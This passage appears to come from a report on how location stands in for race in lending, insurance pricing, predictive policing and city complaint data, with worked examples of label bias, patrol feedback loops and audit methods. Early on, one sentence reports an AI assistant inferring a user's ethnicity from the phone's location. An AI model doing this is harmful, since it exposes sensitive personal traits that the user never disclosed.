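Prices by area also jump at the boundary. Shaham and Ghinita illustrate this with two homes close to each other, one of which gets a much higher insurance premium because of the zone around it. Their remedy replaces the model's scores with a smooth curve, P, that satisfies

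|P(x) − P(y)| ≤ c × |x − y|.

The scores of two places can differ by at most c times the distance between them. A smaller c makes neighbours' scores more alike, while a larger c keeps them closer to the original scores. This limit helps people near a border, but it would do much less for a careful driver in the middle of the expensive area.

When a lender has no record of race, auditors often estimate it from a person's first name, surname and address, using a method called BIFSG. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) explains that such methods are more likely to assign people to a group in ZIP codes where that group predominates. The errors therefore vary by location, and auditors, like insurers, can mistake an effect of place for an effect of race. AI assistants also infer ethnicity from location. In one example from *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis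 of Smartphone Data* (2026), a system suggested that a user might be Hispanic because the phone was in an area with a large Hispanic population.

### Should location stay in the model?

The case for keeping location is clearest when the place itself causes the risk, as with floods. Location can also be useful in less clear-cut cases. Saxena and colleagues want the law to protect location, but they oppose simply dropping proxies, because a ZIP code carries information, such as crime rates, that a mortgage lender may legitimately consider. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank whose system learns that people from a certain postcode often default. The paper quotes the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who think the only sure way to avoid disadvantaging protected groups in such cases is to make all decisions less accurate.

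An area's risk may itself be a result of discrimination. If lenders refused repair loans in a neighbourhood for decades, its roofs may now leak more and its insurance claims may be higher. A model that prices those claims correctly makes today's residents pay for the earlier refusals. Accuracy is also a poor defence when the records contain discriminatory decisions. Feldman and colleagues point out that a less accurate model may be preferable if the accuracy came from copying such decisions. In the two-area example, a model that approved 55% in both areas would match the old records less well, which is no loss if the loan officers were wrong.

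Some of this conflict disappears if an insurer can separate the effect of a place from the effect of who lives there. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes three prices. The best-estimate price uses the protected attribute, and the unawareness price leaves it out. The discrimination-free price, which Lindholm and colleagues proposed in 2022, averages the best estimates over the groups. For example, suppose that group A's claims cost $100 more than group B's for reasons the insurer's other data miss, and that flooding adds $50 to the claims of everyone in Area 2, where most of group B lives.

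| Price | Area 1 | Area 2 (floods) |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate for group A | $200 | $250 |
| Best estimate for group B | $100 | $150 |
| Unawareness | $180 | $170 |
| Discrimination-free | $150 | $200 |

The unawareness price is higher in Area 1, although the only physical difference is that the other area floods. The model has in effect weighted the two groups' best estimates by each group's share of the area's residents, 80% and 20%. The discrimination-free price uses the same weights in both areas, each group's 50% share of the whole population, so the prices differ only by the $50 for flooding.

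The discrimination-free price does not settle the dispute. To calculate the best-estimate prices, the insurer has to know the protected attribute of enough customers, and American insurers usually don't record race. If decades of refused loans have left Area 1 with worse roofs for both groups, the discrimination-free price will also include the cost of those roofs.

### Removing, adjusting and adding location data

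Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues (2024), in *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management*, tried removing proxies for race from ResourceRouter, a SoundThinking product that directs police patrols using a model with about 150 inputs. The team, which included two SoundThinking employees, dropped inputs that correlated strongly with an area's racial make-up, refitted the model, and repeated this up to five times. The inputs they dropped most often were the poverty rate, the share of rented homes and median household income. Accuracy did not change significantly in any of the four cities they tested.

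They attribute this to redundancy, because related inputs often became much more influential once others were removed. They also acknowledge that the software may still be sending patrols to the same places. When a model stays accurate after a proxy is removed, the inputs that replace it may predict crime without tracking race, or they may together reproduce the proxy. Comparing the patrol maps before and after the removal would help to show which is true, but the team measured only accuracy and the inputs' correlations with race.

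Another option is to keep an input but change its values. Feldman and colleagues "repair" an input by giving it the same distribution in every group while preserving each person's rank within their own group. In their invented example, women's test scores average 550 and men's 400, and the repaired scores average 475 for both. A woman with 750 and a man with 500, who rank equally high within their own groups, both get 625. A partial repair moves each score only part of the way to its repaired value, which preserves more accuracy but also more of the disparity.

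The repair method is poorly suited to location. It needs values with a natural order, which postcodes don't have, and Feldman and colleagues left unordered categories out of their experiments. It would work on a house's height above the nearest river, but the insurer would then have the wrong height for some houses. Saxena and colleagues, citing later research, regard such repairs as ineffective in practice.

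Sharma adjusts an input using the person's other data, so the lender needs the protected attribute only while developing the adjustment. Sharma tested this on education in a model that predicts Californians' incomes. People whose race the census records as "some other race" made up about 12% of the sample but 29% of those without a high-school diploma. A mild adjustment cut the 29% to 24% and kept 89% of the accuracy that education added to the model. A strong one cut it to 14% and kept 51%. Sharma adjusted only one input here, and if several inputs together identify the group, as the school, supermarket and bus route did, adjusting one of them may leave most of the gap in outcomes in place.

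Excluding protected attributes does not always hurt the group one would expect. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lender whose models exclude race and gender. Loans to Black borrowers and to men earned lower profits than other loans, which suggests that these borrowers got relatively favourable prices. The team traced the profit differences to miscalibration.

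The best evidence for adding location data comes from property tax. American counties tax a home according to an estimate of its market value, often based on only a few facts such as its size and age. Such estimates tend towards the local average, so owners of cheap homes pay too much and owners of expensive ones too little. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, found this pattern in 98% of counties. They then fitted models for 1,619 counties with and without census data on each home's block group, such as income and education but not race. They measured accuracy and fairness, meaning how evenly the tax falls on cheap and expensive homes. Adding the census data changed both significantly in 238 counties and improved both in 229 of those. It also lowered estimates on average in low-income neighbourhoods and in those where more than about 30% of residents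 were Black.

Estimates can therefore become fairer without becoming less accurate, at least where the existing ones are crude. In the other 85% of counties, the census data made no significant difference. The results describe neighbourhoods rather than owners, so some of the benefit may go to white owners in Black areas. The team judged accuracy by sale prices, which may be too low in Black neighbourhoods, as with home valuations for lenders. However, a low estimate benefits the owner when it is used to set a tax bill.

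## How do the data themselves differ from place to place?

The records that a model learns from contain errors that vary with location, and removing or adjusting inputs does not correct them. Police record more of the offences that happen where they patrol, people in some areas report problems sooner than people in others, and lenders know less about some borrowers. A model's predictions can add to the imbalance when they are used to direct patrols, because officers sent to an area will mostly file reports about that area.

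### Arrests and offences

American judges often use risk scores when deciding whether to detain someone before trial. The scores are meant to estimate the risk that a person will commit a crime, but the models learn from arrests because no one has a record of every offence. This mismatch, a form of label bias, can make a person's address a misleading predictor of crime.

Suppose police make an arrest for one in five offences in a heavily patrolled district and one in ten elsewhere. Two people, one from each area, have three arrests each. Because people's behaviour changes, suppose also that each person's future offending moves halfway from its past level to an average of 20 offences.

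| | Heavily patrolled district | Lightly patrolled district |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests so far | 3 | 3 |
| Likely past offences | 15 | 30 |
| Expected future offences | 17.5 | 25 |
| Expected future arrests | 3.5 | 2.5 |

A model that predicts arrests correctly gives the first person a higher score, but a judge who reads that score as a forecast of crime will detain the wrong person.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites evidence that arrests depend on place. In Seattle, the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who delivered them. Another team used mobile phone movements to measure speeding, and found that the number of speeding tickets differed between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for how much people sped.

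Their model has two equations, which apply both to the past and to the future:

behaviour = β × enforcement + personal factors

arrests = α × enforcement + γ × behaviour + chance.

Enforcement is the level of policing in the person's neighbourhood. Every variable has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and δ is the covariance between a person's past and future personal factors, which measures how far they persist. In the paper's simulation, α, γ and δ are all 0.4. If β is zero, so that neighbourhood has no link with behaviour, the equations in the paper's supplement imply the following typical errors, where predicting the average for everyone would score 1.

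| Model trained on arrests | Error in predicting arrests | Error in predicting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests only | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.91 | 1.07 |

Adding the neighbourhood to a model improves its predictions of arrests, which are the only predictions a developer can check, but makes its predictions of behaviour worse than having no model.

The paper proves a general version. An input should stay out if, among people who are otherwise alike, it correlates positively with the recorded outcome and negatively with the real one, or the reverse. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. In the model above, expanding the squared error shows that the neighbourhood helps only if

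Cov(future behaviour, enforcement | past arrests) > ½ × Cov(future arrests, enforcement | past arrests).

With the other links at 0.4, this requires a β of about 0.38 or more, which means neighbourhood would have to be linked to behaviour almost as strongly as enforcement directly affects arrests. But if the recorded outcome differs from the real one only by random error, extra inputs generally do no harm.

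Neighbourhood may well be linked to crime strongly enough to meet this condition, but nobody can measure the strength of that link, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues accept. They took records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in one large American county between 2013 and 2019, trained models on later arrests, and simulated the offending that they couldn't observe. According to their preprint, *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023), the model without location predicted offending better when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend again than others of the same age and record. The model with location did better when they assumed that those people were sufficiently more likely to offend again. The data don't show which assumption is right, so a developer who includes the address is making a claim about crime that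 the accuracy figures do not support.

The argument is easier to test where the real outcome can be observed. Health systems use predicted spending to choose patients for extra care, but white patients tend to cost more than equally sick minority patients because they are more likely to get treatment. The same preprint compares a model with 150 predictors to one with 128, which leaves out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it enrolled more Black patients. The comparison used a synthetic copy of the original data and no neighbourhood variable, but the same reasoning applies to neighbourhoods. A better remedy, where possible, is to collect the real outcome, at least for a sample.

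Label bias also affects audits. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System (2023)* notes that comparing people with similar arrest records makes risk tools look fairer than they may be, because the comparison assumes that an offence is equally likely to lead to arrest in every group. The paper instead estimates the number of offences by dividing the number of arrests by an arrest rate estimated from national surveys. This estimate depends on people answering the surveys honestly.

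### How quickly residents report problems

American cities find out about many fallen trees and potholes because someone calls. New York's 311 service gets over three million reports a year. An area with few reports may have few problems or few people who report them, and the counts alone can't show which.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to tell the two apart using duplicate reports. The first report proves that a problem exists. After that, the number of further reports depends only on how often people report it. If reports of a problem arrive independently at a constant rate λ, the estimate is

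λ = number of further reports ÷ total days between the first report and the end of observation,

and the expected delay between the problem and its first report is 1/λ.

For example, suppose two areas each have 100 reported potholes and the city watches each pothole for ten days after its first report. Residents send 200 further reports in one area and 50 in the other. That is 0.2 and 0.05 reports per pothole per day, so a new pothole waits on average 5 days for its first report in one area and 20 days in the other. If an unreported pothole lasts 20 days before a road crew happens to fill it, about 2% go unreported in the first area and 37% in the second. The first area therefore had about 102 potholes in total and the second about 158.

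The observation period cannot be set to end just before the second report, because the count would then always be zero. Liu and colleagues ended it when an inspector or a repair crew came, or after 100 days in their main analysis. They proved that an end point is valid if it depends on the reporting rate only through the reports received so far. They applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020, adjusting for the type of problem, the condition and size of the tree, and an inspector's rating of the risk.

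| Problem with an average-sized tree | Average delay, Manhattan | Average delay, Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Damage to roots, sewer or pavement | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

The differences were larger between smaller areas, with reporting rates three times as high in downtown Manhattan as in Queens. Reporting was faster in census tracts with higher incomes and more white residents, and slower in those with more Black residents. These associations were weak compared with the gaps between places. An increase of one standard deviation in the white share of residents was associated with a 5.8% higher reporting rate. Reporting was slightly faster where more residents were Hispanic, and poverty had no clear association with reporting speed.

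Part of Manhattan's advantage probably comes from people who don't live there. Liu and colleagues count reports from visitors, and adjusting for residents per square mile would not fully account for the office workers and tourists who walk past a broken branch in Midtown. Whatever the cause, the highest-risk problems took up to 2 days from occurrence to repair in Manhattan and up to 14 in Queens. Reporting is only part of the difference, since residents of the Bronx reported problems quickly but the city responded slowly.

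Results from over 900,000 reports in Chicago were similar to those from New York for density and the share of Black residents, but some other characteristics were related to reporting differently. So a correction fitted in New York can't simply be applied elsewhere.

The method also needs several people to notice the same problem independently, so it doesn't work for problems like bed bugs or a cold flat. Yet heating and hot water make up 35.9% of New York's 311 complaints, and *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data* (Boxer, Hong and colleagues, 2025) develops other methods to estimate how many heating and hot water problems go unreported.

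Crime data also depend on which reports the police decide to record. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) describes findings from Kensington, where police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class ones, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain. Using victims' reports instead of arrests therefore doesn't remove the problem. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) summarises a simulation for Bogotá that generated crimes and then deleted some according to each district's reporting rate. The models predicted fewer hot spots in districts where people reported less, regardless of how much crime occurred there.

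Prejudice among officers can cause police records to overstate or understate an area's crime. Brantingham, in *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing*, distinguishes crimes that bring officers into contact with victims from those that bring them into contact with suspects. An officer who takes a Black burglary victim less seriously may record the burglary as vandalism, which lowers the area's predicted risk and leads to fewer patrols. An officer who is harsher on Black suspects may record a trespass as a burglary, which raises the predicted risk and leads to more patrols. Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, simulated both kinds of misrecording. According to Semsar and colleagues, upgrading 10% of crimes noticeably changed the model's parameters, while downgrading had to be more extensive to have the same effect. The distinction between victim and suspect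 contact explains how an area can get too many patrols for drugs and too few for burglary.

### Thin credit files and borrowed models

A lender's records can be accurate and still contain little information about an applicant. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used files on 50 million Americans to study how well VantageScore 3.0, the credit score from the North Carolina comparison, predicted default for all mortgage applicants, including those whom lenders refused. Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether these applicants fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years.

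The score's AUC, a measure of accuracy, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the quarter with the lowest incomes. Training separate models for each group, or giving minority applicants more weight in training, barely narrowed the gap, even with machine-learning models that used 219 items from each file. About half of the gap came from what the files contained, such as few loans, a short history or past defaults. Blattner and Nelson attribute the rest partly to lenders who don't report missed payments and partly to real differences in how predictable default is.

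A noisy score pulls people towards the average for those who look like them. Suppose a lender estimates an applicant's chance of repaying as

estimate = w × (what her own record suggests) + (1 − w) × (average for similar applicants),

where w is larger when her record is more informative. Her record suggests 90%, the average is 60% and the cut-off is 70%. With a full file (w = 0.8) her estimate is 84% and she gets the loan. With a thin one (w = 0.3) it is 69% and she doesn't. The estimates can be perfectly calibrated in both cases. Noise has the opposite effect in a group whose average is above the cut-off. Where the average is 80%, someone whose record suggests 50% would be refused with a full file (56%) and approved with a thin one (71%).

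Noise in credit scores does most harm to good applicants in groups that lenders already regard as risky. In Blattner and Nelson's model of the mortgage market, making the scores equally precise for everyone would cut the gaps in approval rates by up to half. That figure depends on assumptions about how lenders combine information, and the study leaves out interest rates. It also compares groups of people, identified partly by name and address, and doesn't measure noise by neighbourhood. But a lender would make more mistakes in postcodes where many people have thin credit files. The effect may also last, since people who can't borrow don't build up the record that would help them borrow later.

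Data from mobile phones have a similar weakness. If an app supplies locations from 8% of the people in one district and 2% in another, equal numbers of recorded visits represent four times as many real visits in the second. An analyst who knows the two percentages can rescale the counts, but the 2% may not resemble their neighbours, and a pattern based on so few people will be less reliable even after rescaling.

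In the most extreme shortage, a place has no local data and uses a model built elsewhere. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of the Ohio Risk Assessment System, which was built from a sample of 452 defendants in Ohio and adopted by jurisdictions across the United States. That sample is small even for Ohio. If 45 of the defendants shared some characteristic and 30% of them reoffended, the margin of error on that rate would be about ±13 percentage points.

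The same record also means different things in different places, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. If three arrests stand for 30 offences where the model was built but 15 where a court uses it, the model will overstate the danger from the court's defendants. Checking it against local arrests would reveal at most part of the error, because those arrests reflect local policing too. Recent simulations also suggest that results don't carry over from one city to another. PredPol's algorithm would have concentrated drug patrols on Black areas of Oakland, but when Semsar and colleagues trained it on all of Baltimore's crime records for 2018 and 2019, it gave more officers on average to white neighbourhoods.

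### The Oakland simulation

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared Oakland police records of drug crime in 2010 with estimates of drug use, which they made by applying a national health survey to a synthetic population that matched the city's residents. The survey implied that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but recorded drug crimes were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard. These mostly poor and non-white areas had about 200 times as many recorded drug crimes as places outside them.

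Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and noted which map squares it would have marked for extra patrols. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times that rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups. They repeated the run assuming that officers would find 20% more crime in the marked squares, and fed the extra records back into the algorithm. The predicted crime rate in those squares rose increasingly above the rate elsewhere.

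PredPol's defenders objected that the company trains on crime reports, not arrests, and doesn't predict drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum replies that the Oakland records were crime reports, including incidents that led to no arrest, and that she and Isaac chose drugs because the health survey offered an independent comparison. Some departments did use the software for drug offences, so the company's denial was too broad. Another objection is that people don't always take drugs at home. About 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which Lum considers more likely than dealing to happen near home. That is reasonable for drug use, but police mostly see what happens on the street, and dealing may actually be concentrated in a few places.

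The 20% is an assumption, and it largely determines how fast the loop grows. The study also did not use PredPol's actual predictions, which The Markup obtained five years later. Oakland never used the software, though it had budgeted $158,400 for it. According to The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, the police cancelled the contract after an internal committee found no credible evidence that the software reduced crime and raised concerns about its effect on minority neighbourhoods.

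### An urn model of patrols

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) showed mathematically why predictive policing can create a feedback loop. In their model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for every recorded incident in A and a black ball for every one in B. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If she finds an incident there, she adds another ball of the same colour. She never learns what happened in the other area.

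Suppose that A and B have the same amount of crime, that each starts with one record, and that the officer finds an incident on every visit. The first three days might go like this:

| Day | Records in A and B, morning | Chance of going to A | Goes to | Records in A and B, evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 50% | A | 2 and 1 |
| 2 | 2 and 1 | 67% | A | 3 and 1 |
| 3 | 3 and 1 | 75% | A | 4 and 1 |

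The chance of this sequence is ½ × ⅔ × ¾, or one in four, and three visits to B are just as likely. So half the time the officer spends all three days in one area, twice as often as if she had tossed a fair coin each morning. Every record is accurate, but after three days in the same area, 80% of the records come from a place where half the crime occurs.

More days don't correct this. In the long run, A's share of the visits settles at a random value drawn from a Beta(n_A, n_B) distribution, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of records at the start. With one record each, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one area ends up with more than three-quarters of the visits. If the officer finds crime on only some visits, the share settles more slowly, but the result is the same.

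Starting with more records makes the outcome less erratic but preserves any initial imbalance. Suppose A has 20 records and B has 10, only because police used to patrol A twice as often. A's expected share the next day is

(20/30) × (21/31) + (10/30) × (20/31) = 2/3,

exactly what it was before. On average, A will keep getting two-thirds of the visits forever.

When the areas differ in crime, the result is more extreme. If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B's records grow slightly faster in proportion to their number, which brings more visits, and eventually almost all the visits go to B. Ensign and colleagues think a fair allocation would give B 52% of the visits, its share of the crime. The shift is slow in this example. If each area starts with 100 records, A will still have roughly 40% of the total when B reaches 10,000. The shift is much faster when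 the difference in crime is larger or when the model discards old data, as PredPol's did.

The proposed correction is to ignore some of the incidents that officers find. When the officer finds an incident in A, she adds it to the records only with a probability equal to B's current share of the balls, and the reverse for B. Suppose A and B have equal crime, A gets 90 of every 100 visits, and each visit finds one incident. The officer keeps about 10% of the 90 incidents from A and 90% of the 10 from B, which is nine from each. In general, the chance of adding a record is then

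for A: p_A × λ_A × p_B, and for B: p_B × λ_B × p_A,

where p is an area's share of the balls and λ is its crime rate. The factor p_A × p_B is the same in both, so the records build up in proportion to crime. The example throws away 82 of 100 records. Ensign and colleagues point out that one could instead keep them all and give each a weight inversely proportional to the chance of a visit, as survey statisticians do.

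Police also hear about crimes from residents, who send in reports regardless of where officers are. Ensign and colleagues added these reports to their model and tested it on Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. They compared the area with the most recorded drug incidents first to the area with the second most, then to a randomly chosen area with only seven. The last row of the table comes from their formula, with residents' reports and officers' discoveries weighted equally.

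| Share of visits to the area with the most records | Against the second-highest area | Against the random area |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to estimated crime | 57% | 61% |
| Records from officers' discoveries only | 100% | 100% |
| Half residents' reports, half discoveries | 60% | 66% |

The reports remove most of the distortion. This helps software that forecasts burglary, which victims mostly report themselves, more than software that forecasts drug offences. But the calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in every area, and differences in reporting would make the result in the last row worse or better. When Ensign and colleagues ran the PredPol algorithm for a simulated year, 300 times, its allocations varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right level. After the correction, they fluctuated around that level.

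### Objections and field evidence

Ensign and colleagues' correction works only if a visiting officer finds crime in proportion to how much there is. If drug dealing happens on the street in one area and indoors in another, patrols will find more of it in the first even if both areas have the same amount of crime and get the same number of visits, and the correction will preserve that difference. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if discovered and reported crime do not reflect the true amount of crime.

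The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, an area that gets more of them should have less crime to report, which would reduce later patrols there and weaken the feedback loop. Whether this outweighs the effect of officers finding more crime is an empirical question, and the answer is probably different for car theft than for drug possession.

The main field evidence is a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers got a map of 20 boxes chosen by either an algorithm or a human analyst. The source was picked at random, and officers did not know which it was. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found that the ethnic mix of arrests was about the same on both kinds of day (p = 0.70). Total arrests in each division were unchanged or slightly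 lower on the algorithm's days, but arrests were about twice as frequent inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts'.

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the doubling to the algorithm choosing places with more crime. Arrests per reported crime support them:

| Division | Analyst's boxes | Algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 10.3% | 10.7% |

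Only the Foothill difference was statistically significant, and it favoured the algorithm. This is evidence that switching from analysts to software did not make arrests more skewed over several months, but Brantingham and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether police arrested Black and Latino people out of proportion to their offending, or whether stops and searches increased without leading to arrests.

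The trial was also poorly suited to detecting feedback. Semsar and colleagues object that it did not examine where patrols would concentrate after long use of the software. Randomising by day makes such feedback hard to detect, because crimes recorded on the algorithm's days and the analysts' days presumably went into the same database, so any loop would affect both. The software also forecast only burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, the kind of crime for which the urn model predicts a weak loop. Brantingham and colleagues warn that there may be reason for pessimism if police use arrests or discretionary offences instead. The trial and the Oakland simulation therefore conflict less than the dispute around them suggests.

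Semsar and colleagues' simulation for Baltimore is the most direct comparison of predictive policing software with hot-spot policing, the older practice of sending officers to wherever past crime was highest. Both produced feedback loops. Over 300 simulated days, predictive policing was more accurate and on average less biased, but its bias grew faster, so hot-spot policing might be less biased over a longer period. Since hot-spot policing can be done with simple statistics, abandoning machine learning would not by itself end the feedback loop.

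## How can outsiders test a model they cannot see?

Companies rarely let outsiders inspect their models, so journalists, regulators and researchers usually have to work from the results. They can compare results across areas with different populations, or submit the same fictional customer's details with several addresses. If they have individual records that omit race, they can estimate it from names and addresses. These methods measure different things, so one can show a gap where another shows none.

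### Comparing areas by their make-up

The simplest method needs only census figures and one result per area, such as an average premium or an approval rate. The auditor fits a regression across the areas:

outcome = a + b × minority share + c₁ × first risk measure + c₂ × second risk measure + … + error.

The coefficient b is the expected difference in outcome between an area where all residents belong to a minority and one where none do, if both have the same values of the risk measures. The Consumer Federation of America's study of home insurance used a similar formula. Saxena and colleagues cite a 2016 Bloomberg investigation, which found that Amazon's same-day delivery disproportionately excluded minority neighbourhoods and that income alone could not explain the disparity.

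The coefficient describes areas, and reading it as a statement about people is a mistake known as the ecological fallacy. Suppose a lender approves 70% of loan applicants in North, which is 20% minority, and 50% in South, which is 60% minority. The line through these points has b = −0.5, which suggests that white applicants are 50 percentage points more likely to get a loan. But quite different treatment of individuals can produce the same two approval rates.

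| What the lender does | Minority applicants approved (North, South) | White applicants approved (North, South) | Overall: minority, white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours white applicants equally in both areas | 30%, 30% | 80%, 80% | 30%, 80% |
| Treats neighbours alike | 70%, 50% | 70%, 50% | 55%, 63% |
| Favours minority applicants over their neighbours | 80%, 55% | 67.5%, 42.5% | 61%, 59% |

These are only three of the possibilities, because the area figures fit any gap between 79 points in favour of white applicants and 46 points in favour of minority applicants. Some statistical methods estimate individual disparities from area data, but McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, warn that these methods depend on strong assumptions that are hard to verify. This uncertainty does not matter if the complaint is about the areas themselves.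 If an insurer sets one rate for a whole ZIP code, it treats neighbours alike, and b measures what the auditor wants to know.

Leaving out a measure of risk causes a different error. Suppose an insurer adds $10 to the premium for each claim per 1,000 cars and ignores minority share. Suppose also that areas have one more claim per 1,000 cars for every ten points of minority share. A regression without claims will show premiums $80 higher in a 90% minority area than in a 10% one. The error in b equals the effect of the missing variable multiplied by how much that variable rises with minority share. Including a poor measure of claims removes only part of the error, which was one difficulty with ProPublica's comparison of premiums and losses.

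Adding controls can also hide a disparity. The *Fair Lending Self-Assessment* by RATA Associates, a consultancy, advises lenders to control for credit score, debt and the size of the loan relative to the home's value, among other things. Suppose a valuation model puts a $200,000 house in a Black neighbourhood at $180,000. A buyer who borrows $160,000 then appears to be borrowing 89% of the home's value instead of 80%, and the lender charges her more. The regression compares her with other people borrowing 89%, so her price looks normal and the effect of the low valuation goes undetected.

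*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* shows how much the choice of controls can matter. The paper links car insurance quotes for 100 ZIP codes in North Carolina to 1.85 million registered voters, whose race the state records. It gives each voter the average quote for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. With controls for age and sex, Black voters' quotes were $2.55 a month higher than white voters'. Also controlling for each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment cut the gap to $1.74. The smaller figure measures the association between race and quotes beyond what neighbourhood poverty accounts for. For someone who thinks insurers shouldn't charge people more for living in poor neighbourhoods, it leaves out part of the problem.

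### The same customer at different addresses

An auditor who can query the system can change the address and keep everything else the same, as Agarwal and colleagues did with mortgage applications. The North Carolina car insurance quotes came from a public website that already held most other details constant. Every quote was for a driver with a clean record, good credit, the minimum legal cover and a 2017 Honda Accord. The site offered 20 ages and both sexes, giving 4,000 combinations across the 100 ZIP codes.

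If the system always gives the same answer to the same input, a single pair of queries proves that it treats those two addresses differently. A claim about minority areas in general needs many pairs, because quotes differ between places for all sorts of reasons. For an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of d at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about

n = 7.84 × (s ÷ d)² pairs,

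where s is the standard deviation of the difference within a pair. If that is $60, finding a $15 gap takes about 125 pairs and finding a $5 gap takes over 1,100. The pairs must also involve different places. A hundred imaginary drivers sent to the same two ZIP codes reveal a lot about two ZIP codes. Likewise, the North Carolina data have 1.85 million voters but only 100 places, and it is the 100 that limits what one can conclude about minority areas.

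If an auditor submits the same customer details with different addresses at about the same time, the address must have caused any difference in the results. This is stronger evidence than a regression can give, but it doesn't show whether the difference matches a real difference in risk. The result also depends on the customer chosen. An auditor who always submits a driver with good credit will miss a penalty that applies only to people with bad credit.

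The biggest limitation of address swaps is that real people's other details change with their address. In the earlier example of a lender that deletes the address but keeps the applicant's school, a swap would find no gap because the model no longer receives an address, yet the model approves 49% of one group and 61% of the other. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* points out that fixing the driver's profile removes any effect of race on premiums through credit, driving record or choice of car. The gap in real premiums could be larger or smaller than the gap in quotes. An auditor could instead give each address the typical credit score and car of the people who live there, but the resulting gap would combine the effect of the address with differences that the insurer may be entitled to consider.

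Some systems are also hard to query. Outsiders can get quotes from an insurer's website for invented drivers, but a mortgage lender checks the applicant's credit file, which an invented applicant wouldn't have.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

When an auditor has no record of people's race, the usual remedy in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a simpler version of BIFSG that leaves out first names. It starts with the racial mix of people who have a given surname and adjusts it for where the person lives:

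P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

The last term is the share of all members of that race who live in the area. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the final step is to divide each value by the total over all races to make the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 40% to group B, and that 0.0001 of all members of A and 0.00002 of all members of B live in the person's area. Then

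- for A: 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00006
- for B: 0.4 × 0.00002 = 0.000008
- P(A | surname, area) = 0.00006 ÷ 0.000068 = 0.88.

The address raises the probability from 60% to 88%. If the same person moves to an area where the two shares are reversed, the probability falls to 23%. An auditor who assigns everyone to their most likely group will now put her in the wrong group, although her race hasn't changed.

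The errors therefore fall mainly on people who differ from their neighbours. Argyle and Barber (2023), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, checked the method against the race that voters in Florida and North Carolina had reported. It was wrong for about 15% of voters overall but failed to identify about a third of Black voters. In the wealthiest census tracts it misclassified nearly all Black voters, mostly as white. White voters were most often misclassified in the poorest tracts. Argyle and Barber attribute this to surnames such as Brown and Johnson being common among both Black and white Americans, so that the prediction depends on the address.

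Surnames add nothing to the race estimate for about a tenth of Americans. The Census Bureau's newest surname table, released in April 2026, lists only the 156,620 surnames that at least 100 people have, according to Dasanaike and Imai's *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026). Analysts usually give everyone else the national racial mix, which cancels out of the formula, so the estimate is the racial make-up of their area. In the two states they studied, this affected 16 to 18% of Asian voters and 10 to 12% of Hispanic voters, compared with 6 to 11% of white voters.

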